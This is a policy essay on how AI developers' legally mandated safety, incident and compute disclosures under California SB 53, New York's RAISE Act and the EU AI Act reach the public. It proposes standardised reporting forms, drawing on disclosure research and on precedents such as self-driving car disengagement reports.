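# Making mandated AI safety and compute disclosures informative to the public

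## What AI developers must disclose, and who may see it

Mandated AI disclosure is information about AI models that the law requires a company to publish or give to a public body. California has required it from the developers of the most powerful models since January 2026. New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027, and the European Union has imposed related duties since August 2025. Companies must disclose how they assess the dangers of their models, what has gone wrong with them and, in Europe, how much computing power went into them. They publish some of this information on their websites. Much of the rest goes to an agency, such as California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) or the EU's AI Office, which does not make it public.

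The American laws apply to developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers train a model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs improve. Each step of arithmetic in this process, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 of these operations. A machine performing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to reach that number. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which train an existing model further. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of passing this threshold. Most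 of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The document outsiders are most likely to see is the system card, a developer's own report on what a model can do, how the developer tested it, what safeguards it has and what risks remain. Companies published system cards before any law required them, and SB 53 lets developers comply by including the required information in them.

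### Why legislators chose disclosure over licensing

To guard against dangerous AI models, a government could require approval before their release, as it does for medicines. In May 2026, reporters learned that the Trump administration was considering such a rule for certain frontier models, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to Food and Drug Administration review, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

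California went another way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group convened by the governor issued in June of that year, rested its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify", and SB 53 cites the report in its findings. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that legislators face an evidence dilemma: if they act early they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is a way of collecting evidence in the meantime. The companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check what they claim. (The guide's writers are not outsiders to the scheme.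 One has since moved to OES and another to Anthropic, an AI developer.)

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement has to start from media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. That is a fair reading, because OES receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but the act does not provide for inspections of companies. The act does, however, require a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, so a reader who can show that a company's conduct departs from its framework has found a possible violation. Much of the verifying falls to journalists, researchers and employees, and outsiders can only do it with documents they can find, understand and compare.

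### What each law requires

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended, final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars. The two states now require nearly identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* tells a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while SB 53 only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. It is unclear whether New York will enforce this difference. The agency responsible in New York is a new body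 inside the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

Illinois SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

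The EU's AI Act also covers smaller developers and models. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, regardless of revenue. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 51 presumes such a risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

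| Law | Item | Who receives it | What the public sees | Form | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York | Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Anyone | The document on the company's site, less redactions | Free text on ten topics | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
| California, New York | Transparency report, basic facts (all frontier developers) | Anyone | The report on the company's site | Seven facts in no set layout | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model |
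| California, New York | Transparency report, risk assessments (large developers) | Anyone | Summaries on the company's site | Free text | At or before release |
| California | Assessments of risk from internal use (large developers) | OES | Nothing | Written summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| New York | Assessments of risk from internal use (large developers) | DIGIT | Nothing | Written summary | Within 30 days of each quarter's end, or on a schedule that DIGIT accepts |
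| California | Critical safety incident report | OES | Nothing | Four short entries | Within 15 days of discovery |
| New York | Critical safety incident report | DIGIT | Nothing | Four short entries | Within 72 hours |
| California | Yearly reports on incidents and on whistleblowers | Legislature and governor | Anonymised, aggregated information | Reports by OES and the attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |
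| New York | Yearly report on incidents | Governor and legislative leaders | Anonymised, aggregated information | Report by DIGIT | From 1 January 2028 |
| New York | Disclosure statement: names, addresses, main owners, contacts (large developers) | DIGIT | Not among the documents that a company must post | DIGIT's own form | By 1 January 2027, then every two years or on a material change |
| Illinois | Framework, incident reports, independent audits | The public for the framework, the state for incidents | The framework | Similar to California | From the start of 2027 |
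| EU | Summary of training content | Anyone | The summary | AI Office template | When the model goes on the market |
| EU | Technical documentation, including training compute and energy use | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing | Fixed list of contents | Kept current |
| EU | Documentation for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Nothing, unless the provider chooses | Fixed list of contents | Kept current |
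| EU | Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | European Commission | The model's name on a Commission list | Notification | Within two weeks |
| EU | Serious incident report (systemic-risk models) | AI Office | Nothing | Written report | Without undue delay |
| EU, Code signatories | Safety framework and model report (systemic-risk models) | AI Office | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Free text | Report due by release, with limited exceptions |

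### Four routes for the information

Nearly everything the public can read about a named American model comes from the developer's own website. SB 53 requires the developer to publish its disclosures "clearly and conspicuously", but it prescribes no file format, order of headings or common vocabulary, and it does not require anyone to keep a list of where the documents are. The seven basic facts (the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and the restrictions on use) would fit on a form, but they are of little help in judging danger. The information that does bear on danger comes in summaries the company writes itself, covering its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to follow its framework.

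Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates the law's requirements when it calls these documents "standardized safety frameworks". The California Assembly's own analysis of the bill noted that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and simply has developers explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The California Legislature declared in the act's findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the operative sections make reporting mandatory without making it standardized or objective. They do standardise the topics, which is useful, but developers can answer as they choose. Anyone who wants to know how five developers define a dangerous capability has to find and read five long documents on five websites, then decide whether five different scales measure the same thing.

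The European training summary is the main exception, since the AI Office has issued a template for it, though each provider still publishes its own summary. California has its own law on training data, AB 2013.

Companies also file some information in confidence, including every incident report and every summary of risk from internal use, meaning a company's use of its own models. A developer owes a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and both state laws define deployment as making the model available to a third party. A frontier model used only inside the company therefore has no public document of its own. The developer's general framework must explain how it handles internal use, and the developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment.

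Journalists cannot obtain these filings through a records request, because SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act and the RAISE Act exempts them from New York's freedom-of-information law. For internal-use assessments, the New York exemption cites section 1421, but the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably overlook this error, but someone may challenge the exemption over it. Officials can share the reports with other parts of government. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange them through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would let more officials see the reports but would not give the public access.

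Some of the confidential material is later reported in aggregate. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and California's attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first such report is due a year later and may contain more, because DIGIT can add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Readers will not learn from either state's reports which company had an incident. Under both statutes, the reports go to the governor and the legislature. The agencies are not required to post them, though reports to a legislature normally become public.

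Neither California nor New York requires developers to disclose how many operations were used to train a model, although coverage under both laws depends on that number. Neither requires them to report how many people use a model or how many hours it runs unattended, so incident counts can't be adjusted for use and compared. Both require developers to disclose the "extent" of outside evaluators' involvement but not the evaluators' names, and summaries of results but not the results themselves. Developers don't have to report events that fall outside the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. A company may volunteer any of this information in a system card, and some do. The EU does require a figure for training compute, but it is kept in technical documentation that the AI Office can request and the public can't see.

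### No common repository yet

No state agency had opened a public collection of these documents by early December 2026, and SB 53 does not provide for one. The EU's AI Act provides for a single shared public record of the most powerful models, the Commission's list of models with systemic risk. The list identifies the models but does not include the documents about them.

New York has come closest. The headline of Governor Hochul's 10 November announcement, SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), describes a new portal where large developers register and comply with the RAISE Act's safety, transparency and reporting requirements. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a large developer sets up access, confirms that its representative may act for it and submits its disclosure statement by 1 January 2027. The department's guidance then calls for the internal-use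 summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The National Law Review guide doesn't mention any information that the public can get from the portal, and the frameworks and transparency reports remain on the companies' sites.

DIGIT could change that without going back to the legislature. The RAISE Act lets the office set the form and required contents of the disclosure statement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also cites a clause that lets the department consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". A rule requiring every large developer to submit its public documents through the portal, tagged by topic, would easily fit that clause. The state will also have people able to read the documents. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with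 more than 80 scientists, is to test frontier systems independently and, The Paypers reports, work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit. The centre's mandate is to test and review, though, so someone would still have to decide to build a public index.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer." When it does, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a definition applies. At present others mostly cannot, because no company has to publish the figure on which the definition depends.

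### Attempts to override the state laws

The federal government has been trying for a year to override state AI laws but has not yet succeeded. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a statute under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement with a similar aim. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. SB 53 applies except to the extent that federal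 law preempts (overrides) it.

Congress has moved towards keeping the disclosures. A discussion draft of June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and written much of SB 53 into federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft called for published frameworks, public risk assessments before each release, and outside auditors. In July the same two members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new duties on these developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

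Then Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes section 9(b) so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would fall. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this "floor preemption". She has not released the full text, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Meanwhile, states keep legislating. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, plans to bring back a bill he withdrew earlier in the year on published safety protocols and incident reports, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

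The public record could also shrink without preemption. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let the state agency accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that takes this option in New York must send DIGIT a copy of each report. California doesn't require a copy, so a developer there could report an incident only to the federal government, and OES would have no record of it for its yearly report.

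## Deciding who the disclosure is for and what it must answer

Current laws list the topics an AI developer must cover, but they mostly don't specify who will read the disclosure or how those readers will use it. Whoever designs the form or website has to decide both first, because a fact that helps a safety researcher can be useless to a voter. Research on older disclosure laws offers a way to decide, along with some reasons to doubt that disclosure works at all.

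### The action cycle

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied American disclosure laws for more than a decade, including the rules on company accounts, mortgage lending, food labels and factory pollution. They describe the path from a disclosure to a change in conduct as an action cycle, an idea they developed in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, divide it into six links:

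1. A law sets up a disclosure system.
2. The system makes companies release information that they would otherwise have kept to themselves.
3. Someone outside the company sees the information and weighs it in a decision.
4. That person acts differently because of it.
5. The company notices the change and works out what caused it.
6. The company changes its conduct.

If any link breaks, the later ones do not follow. Even a completed cycle can miss its purpose. Congress required nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. The labels have no effect if shoppers keep choosing biscuits by price and taste, and they do little for shoppers' hearts if they lead them to biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat. AI disclosures could fail in the same way. If customers used safety summaries to find the chatbot that refuses the most requests, developers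 would notice and train their models to refuse more, but the public would be no safer unless the extra refusals were of dangerous requests.

People use a disclosure when it fits into a decision they already make. Fung and colleagues call such information "embedded" and give three conditions for it. The information must be valuable to the reader, suit the decision in its form, time and place, and be understood. Labels on hazardous chemicals at work had little impact, partly because workers could seldom change jobs or improve their conditions. Figures on hospital errors did little for patients, who rarely plan a hospital stay and tend to take their doctor's advice. Restaurant hygiene grades, which diners see in the window as they decide where to eat, meet all three conditions.

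The company also has to be able to use the response. A carmaker with a design cycle of three or four years can't react quickly when buyers avoid cars that roll over. A cereal company may blame a rival's advertising for falling sales when shoppers actually want less sugar. So a bank that turns down an AI model over its safety record should tell the developer why, or the developer may conclude that the price was too high.

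Some companies act before anyone has responded to their disclosures. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures on how much they released. An AI developer might likewise run an extra test because it expects a hostile reading of its system card, but it will only do this if it believes somebody competent will read the card.

### The case that nobody reads

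Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, examine a similar chain of steps and conclude that it almost never works. They reviewed research on consumer loans, medical consent, contract small print and other fields, and found that disclosure generally failed to inform people or improve their decisions. They write that success requires "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, companies and readers.

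Part of the problem is that each document is long and hard to understand, and the number of documents makes it worse. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) gives the example of American mortgages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used experiments to design a much better loan form, which scored well in the laboratory. At a real closing, however, borrowers receive at least 50 forms, of which the Bureau's is only one.

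Other scholars accept much of this evidence but not the conclusion. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, calls the claim that disclosures almost never work "far too broad". He distinguishes between helping buyers choose among existing products and pushing sellers to improve their products. A law could do one poorly and the other well. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, argues for testing each disclosure empirically rather than presuming that disclosure works or that it doesn't. Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, points out in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that having to report can prompt a firm to review its own conduct. Some of the benefit may therefore come before any outsider reads the disclosure.

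Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is about standard information that a law makes one party give another, such as a borrower or a patient, to help that person choose. Chatbot users are not given a frontier AI framework to sign, and its likely readers are intermediaries, such as journalists, researchers, campaign groups and rating bodies, who explain disclosures to everyone else.

### Whether intermediaries can read for everyone else

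Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that intermediaries can make mandated disclosure work. They argue that watchdogs can get the information without a mandate and often rely on their own tests instead. This is partly true of frontier AI, since anyone with an account can test a released model. But outsiders can't test a model that its developer uses only internally, or a released model with its safeguards switched off, and they can't study an incident that nobody has announced. Fung and colleagues note that private parties cannot compel disclosure and that only a government can require every company to use comparable measures, formats and timing.

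California prescribes no common format and keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential. Its mandate therefore helps intermediaries least with the information that is hardest for them to get on their own.

Another objection is that expert readers may protect only themselves. A company can offer better terms to the few customers who read closely and leave everyone else on the old ones. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a Comcast contract whose small print let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they notified the company within 30 days. A bank that studies a system card could similarly negotiate stricter safeguards for its own staff, but those safeguards would not protect it from a pandemic that someone else started with the same model. Pressure from large customers protects the public only if it changes the model for everyone or changes how the developer works.

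Intermediaries also make mistakes. When American factories began disclosing their toxic releases in pounds, journalists widely treated pounds as a measure of danger. Headlines about the "worst polluters" encouraged managers to cut the total weight of chemicals rather than the risk from toxicity and exposure. A newspaper that ranked AI developers by number of reported incidents would make a similar error, because the developer with the most users, or the most honest reporting, could come out worst. Campaign groups also have their own interests, and Fung and colleagues warn that an environmental group may exaggerate a threat to attract members.

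Intermediaries are still needed. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, an earlier paper in the same series, Fung, Graham and Weil (2002) observe that the people who benefit from disclosure are rarely organised, while the companies that bear its costs have strong reasons to resist it. They identify organisations that press for improvements as one of the factors that keep a disclosure system from becoming mere paperwork.

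### Who can respond to a frontier model

A diner can avoid a restaurant with a bad grade, but a citizen who learns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon can't protect herself by switching chatbots, because the model can harm her whether or not she uses it. The response has to come from people with some power over the developer.

Mortgage lending offers a better precedent than restaurants. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires American banks to disclose their lending by race, gender, income and census tract. Advocacy groups used the data to build public cases against particular banks, then negotiated with them. Regulators also considered the data when deciding whether to let banks merge. Fung and colleagues rate the system highly effective. Much of its effect probably came from these merger decisions, which banks already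 cared about and the data could influence.

Designers of AI disclosures should look for similar decisions. Legislators have the most direct power, since they can change the thresholds, add duties or fund an agency. Voters act through legislators, slowly and with many other issues in mind, so a disclosure will usually reach them as a news story. A business customer needs the facts by the time it signs or renews a contract. An insurer pricing liability cover needs loss figures it can compare across companies, which the present laws do not provide. An investor will care about anything that could cost the developer money, such as evidence that the developer has broken its own framework. Staff can compare the published account with what they see at work, and can object internally, report to the state or leave. How strongly each group will react to a disclosure is still largely a guess.

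Disclosure can work through bad publicity without any of these decisions. Kwoka and Dupey's *Targeted Transparency as Regulation* distinguishes disclosure that shames a company into behaving better from disclosure that works through the choices of customers and investors. Shaming requires only a reporter who understands the document and a company that cares about the coverage.

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, also say governments should use something other than disclosure when there are no agreed measures, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the agency lacks the capacity to run the system. The first condition arguably applies to frontier AI, because developers do not share a definition of a dangerous capability. Weil and colleagues add that a ban may be better where disclosure would leave an unacceptable hazard in place, as with mercury in food.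 Someone who thinks frontier models pose such a hazard has good reason to prefer licensing. If disclosure is instead a way to collect evidence before choosing rules, as California's approach assumes, legislators are its most important readers, and consumers matter much less.

### The specification gap

Even a law with the right reader in mind can ask for the wrong facts. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, use the term "specification gap" for the distance between what a law is supposed to achieve and the disclosures it demands. They examined the aims behind rules on AI training data, including California's AB 2013, and worked out the minimum disclosure that each aim would need. Here are two of their examples, with AB 2013's requirement alongside:

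| What someone wants to know | What AB 2013 requires | Minimum disclosure needed | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model's training data includes her name and likeness | Whether the datasets include personal information | A way to ask whether the training data contains a particular item | She can try to make the model reveal her information, but if it doesn't, that does not prove the developer left it out |
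| Whether a developer has respected her copyright | Whether the datasets include any copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | The same kind of query | Only someone with access to the training data can confirm that the answers are correct |

A novelist who reads that the datasets include copyrighted material still doesn't know whether they include her novel. Shen and colleagues say that no current policy requires developers to answer that kind of question. They suggest either requiring more revealing disclosures or developing techniques that let outsiders verify a claim while seeing less of the data. A legislature could also promise less about what the disclosures will tell the public.

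SB 53 has a similar gap, between the standardised reporting that its findings call for and the free-text summaries that it accepts. (Shen and colleagues also describe an "enforcement gap", between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do.)

### Four readers of one new model

Starting from a reader's decision and working back to the fields on the form avoids a specification gap. A reader needs a field only if some possible answer would change what they do. The languages a model supports, one of the seven basic facts that SB 53 requires, would fail this test for all four readers below.

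| Reader | Question about the new model | Decision it serves | Minimum information | What California provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Is it more dangerous than the last one, and does anyone besides the company think it is safe enough? | Whether to contact a representative, or how to vote | For each major risk, whether it has risen since the previous model; who checked from outside and whether they agreed | The extent of outside evaluators' involvement, without their names; no required comparison |
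| Reporter | Did the company do what it said it would do before release? | Whether there is a story, and whom to call | The promise in the framework as it stood on the release date; the matching test result or safeguard; any exception and the reason for it; a contact | The framework and transparency report as separate free-text documents; a way to contact the company |
| Safety researcher | Does the evidence support the company's claim about a dangerous capability? | Whether to rely on the claim, repeat the test or dispute it | The test and model version; which safeguards were on; the tools allowed; the number of attempts; the score and the threshold | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
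| Legislator | Does the law cover this model, and does it reveal whether its developer is more careful than others? | Whether to amend the law or fund more checking | Training compute against the legal threshold; the same few safety results for every company's latest model; incidents relative to use | Anonymised incident figures each year from 2027; no training compute |

These needs differ widely. Suppose a system card reports that a model "did not reach" the developer's threshold for helping to make biological weapons. The citizen mainly needs to know whether an outside evaluator agreed. The reporter needs to know whether the company moved the threshold shortly before the test, and the legislator needs to know whether a rival developer would have called the same result a failure.

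The researcher can't do much with the sentence, because it doesn't give the number of attempts. If the model failed at the task in all of 5 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it failed in all of 500, the upper limit would be about 0.6 per cent. A developer could truthfully describe both results in the same words. The researcher also needs to know whether the test questions were in the training data, since a model can score well on questions it was trained on. Shen and colleagues conclude that checking this would require the same kind of query about training data that the novelist needs.

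### Choosing whose needs set the form

No single document can serve all four readers well. The answers a citizen needs take a few sentences, while those a researcher needs could run to dozens of pages for one model. A document written for all four is likely to be too long for the citizen and too vague for the researcher, as many system cards are.

The filing should meet the needs of researchers and legislators, with detailed fields that are the same for every company. An agency or a newspaper can write a short summary from a detailed record, but nobody can recover the number of attempts from a summary that left it out. The disclosure systems that Fung and colleagues rate as highly effective all offer layers of information for different users, some provided by the government and some by intermediaries.

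This choice leaves citizens dependent on someone else to write the short version. If no one does, nobody will read the detailed filing, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would predict. A state that asks for detail should pay someone to read and explain it, and should decide who while it is still drafting the form. If it won't pay, it would do better to make each company answer the citizen's questions in a page of plain language, and accept that researchers will have little means of checking the answers.

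## Writing the reporting form

A detailed filing is useful to researchers and legislators only if every company understands the questions the same way. The form therefore needs a schema, a fixed list of fields with definitions, units and formats that every filing must follow. Without one, companies decide for themselves how much to reveal, as they did under California's law on training data.

### California's "high-level summary"

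Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 categories of information. The law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

The vague wording was a concession to industry. Shen and colleagues found that an earlier version of the bill required "a description" of the data. Opponents doubted that this was technically feasible and said it would expose trade secrets, so legislators changed the phrase to "a high-level summary". They later let developers give the number of data points as a general range.

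Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI posted a short document that touches on all 12 categories, and that Anthropic's is more structured. Shen and colleagues rate Anthropic's as the most detailed of the major postings, with some information on how the company acquired and processed its data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including Search, YouTube and its Pixel phones. Google says the datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which would be true whether they contained one copyrighted photograph or a million novels. A field that accepted only "yes", "no" or "not known" would have required a clearer answer.

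Shen and colleagues conclude that none of these postings is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. Goodwin expects other developers to base their disclosures on the OpenAI and Anthropic documents, so the vagueness may spread. xAI has sued to block the law.

### The EU's compulsory template

The EU prescribes a form for the same kind of information. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has tick-boxes, lists and free-text boxes, with separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data (data generated by another AI model). A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, but the AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026.

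Few companies filed before then. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries and a Microsoft document that resembled one, with none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which two of the three researchers belong, had found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Later that month, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the group thinks need one but for which it found none. Some of the increase comes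 from new models, but the threat of fines probably explains much of it.

The quality is lower than the numbers suggest. The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. Small open projects, such as the Swiss model Apertus, do best. No graded summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta scores above C+ on either measure. A low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because the lab's method treats the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory. But several of the gaps that the lab reported in August are in fields that the template requires:

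| Field | What the template requires | What the lab found |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name of each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, with a link or description | Most providers named Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, without saying which version they used |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken | No provider named the sites |
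| Crawlers (programs that collect web pages) | The name of each crawler | Some providers, including Mistral, left it out |
| Removal of illegal content | The measures taken | Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure; xAI did not mention child sexual abuse material |

If a developer omits its crawler's name, website owners can't block the crawler, and if it omits the version of Common Crawl, researchers can't look up which pages it could have used.

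The free-text boxes also let companies avoid the question. When asked whether public data had been used in training, Microsoft wrote in its document for the Phi-4 model that it obeys the law on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues needed 242 checks to score a summary, and say that more structured fields would have made the work much simpler.

### Bands, percentages and dates

Tick-boxes can be uninformative too. The template has three bands for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range. The top band can't distinguish among the leading models, since Meta had already reported in 2024 that it trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Companies may also report the size in another unit, which makes comparison harder.

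*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* explains that the campaign group Open Future had proposed precise figures. The Commission instead chose broad ranges to protect trade secrets. It could have used narrower ranges, such as ones where the top is three times the bottom, without making companies reveal exact totals.

The 3 per cent rule for large public datasets is better designed. It specifies what to divide by (all the public data of the same type), measures size after filtering, and stops companies from splitting a dataset to avoid naming it. It also keeps the list short, since no more than 33 datasets can each make up more than 3 per cent of the total.

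The rule for websites is harder to apply. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about its scope soon after publication. If a company takes text from 20 million domains, the "top 10 per cent of all domain names" literally means 2 million names, but someone might instead list only the few large sites that together supplied a tenth of the text. A worked example in the instructions would have settled this.

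The form also needs to ask for precise dates. Anthropic says in its summaries that it collected "some data" up to a certain date, but not when it collected the rest. The template does require the month in which the company last obtained data, and the first and last months of any web scraping. It also requires an update every six months if further training has changed the answers, or sooner if the change is significant. A form for safety results would need the dates of testing as well as publication, because a developer may change a model in between.

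### How self-driving cars were ranked by the wrong number

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report a number that was a poor measure of safety. Companies testing self-driving cars with a driver on board had to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often they had a "disengagement". A disengagement meant that the self-driving system switched off because it had detected a failure or because the driver had to take over immediately for safety.

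Each company decided for itself whether safety had required the driver to take over. Google, whose car project became Waymo, used simulations to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, and left out takeovers it judged unnecessary for safety. In mid-2018, Apple switched from counting nearly every takeover to counting only those it considered important, so its figures couldn't be compared with other companies' or even with its own from a few months earlier. Companies also tested on different roads. A car on a quiet suburban street meets fewer hazards per mile than one in central San Francisco, but the DMV counted both miles equally.

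Several news reports ranked the companies anyway and put the Chinese company Baidu first for 2019. Baidu had 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles, while Waymo had 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219. Even if both companies had counted in the same way on the same roads, 6 events would have been too few to support that ranking. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, Baidu's true figure could have been anywhere from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, a range that includes Waymo's figure.

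The ranking also gave companies a reason to discourage test drivers from taking over, which is dangerous. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving car company Cruise, argued in his 2020 essay *The Disengagement Myth* that the figures did not show whether a car was ready to drive by itself.

The revised rules that the DMV proposed in April 2025 would replace disengagement reports with reports of failures that stop the system from driving reliably, vehicles that get stuck on the road, hard braking and miles travelled. Crashes are reported separately. A car's sensors can record hard braking without anyone deciding whether it mattered, although hard braking is sometimes the safest response.

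A form that asks how often testers found dangerous behaviour in an AI model should define "dangerous" for all developers. Letting each developer decide what was dangerous enough to count would repeat the DMV's mistake. The form should also collect a denominator, as the DMV did with miles, so that readers can divide the count by the amount of activity. For an AI model, the denominator could be the number of tests. Without it, a developer could improve its score by testing less. The count and the denominator must cover the same model and the same period. Developers should report them separately, because a rate alone would not show how few events it was based on.

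### Hundreds of millions of records

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send the Commission a record of each decision to remove or restrict a user's content. The Commission opened a public database of these records in September 2023. The database is machine-readable, meaning a program can extract each answer without someone copying it out.

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million records from the first two months of the DSA Transparency Database. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. TikTok could have been stricter, its users could have broken more rules, or the companies could have counted decisions differently. The per-user figure doesn't show which, partly because users of one platform may post far more often than users of another. Decisions per post would have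 been a better measure.

One of the most common reasons platforms gave for a moderation decision was that the content fell outside the "scope of platform service", a category too broad to show much about what the user posted. Readers can't check the post either, because the records don't include it. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) compared 353 million records from eight large social media platforms with the companies' own transparency reports. They found that a substantial share of the data was inconsistent, and that X had the most inconsistencies.

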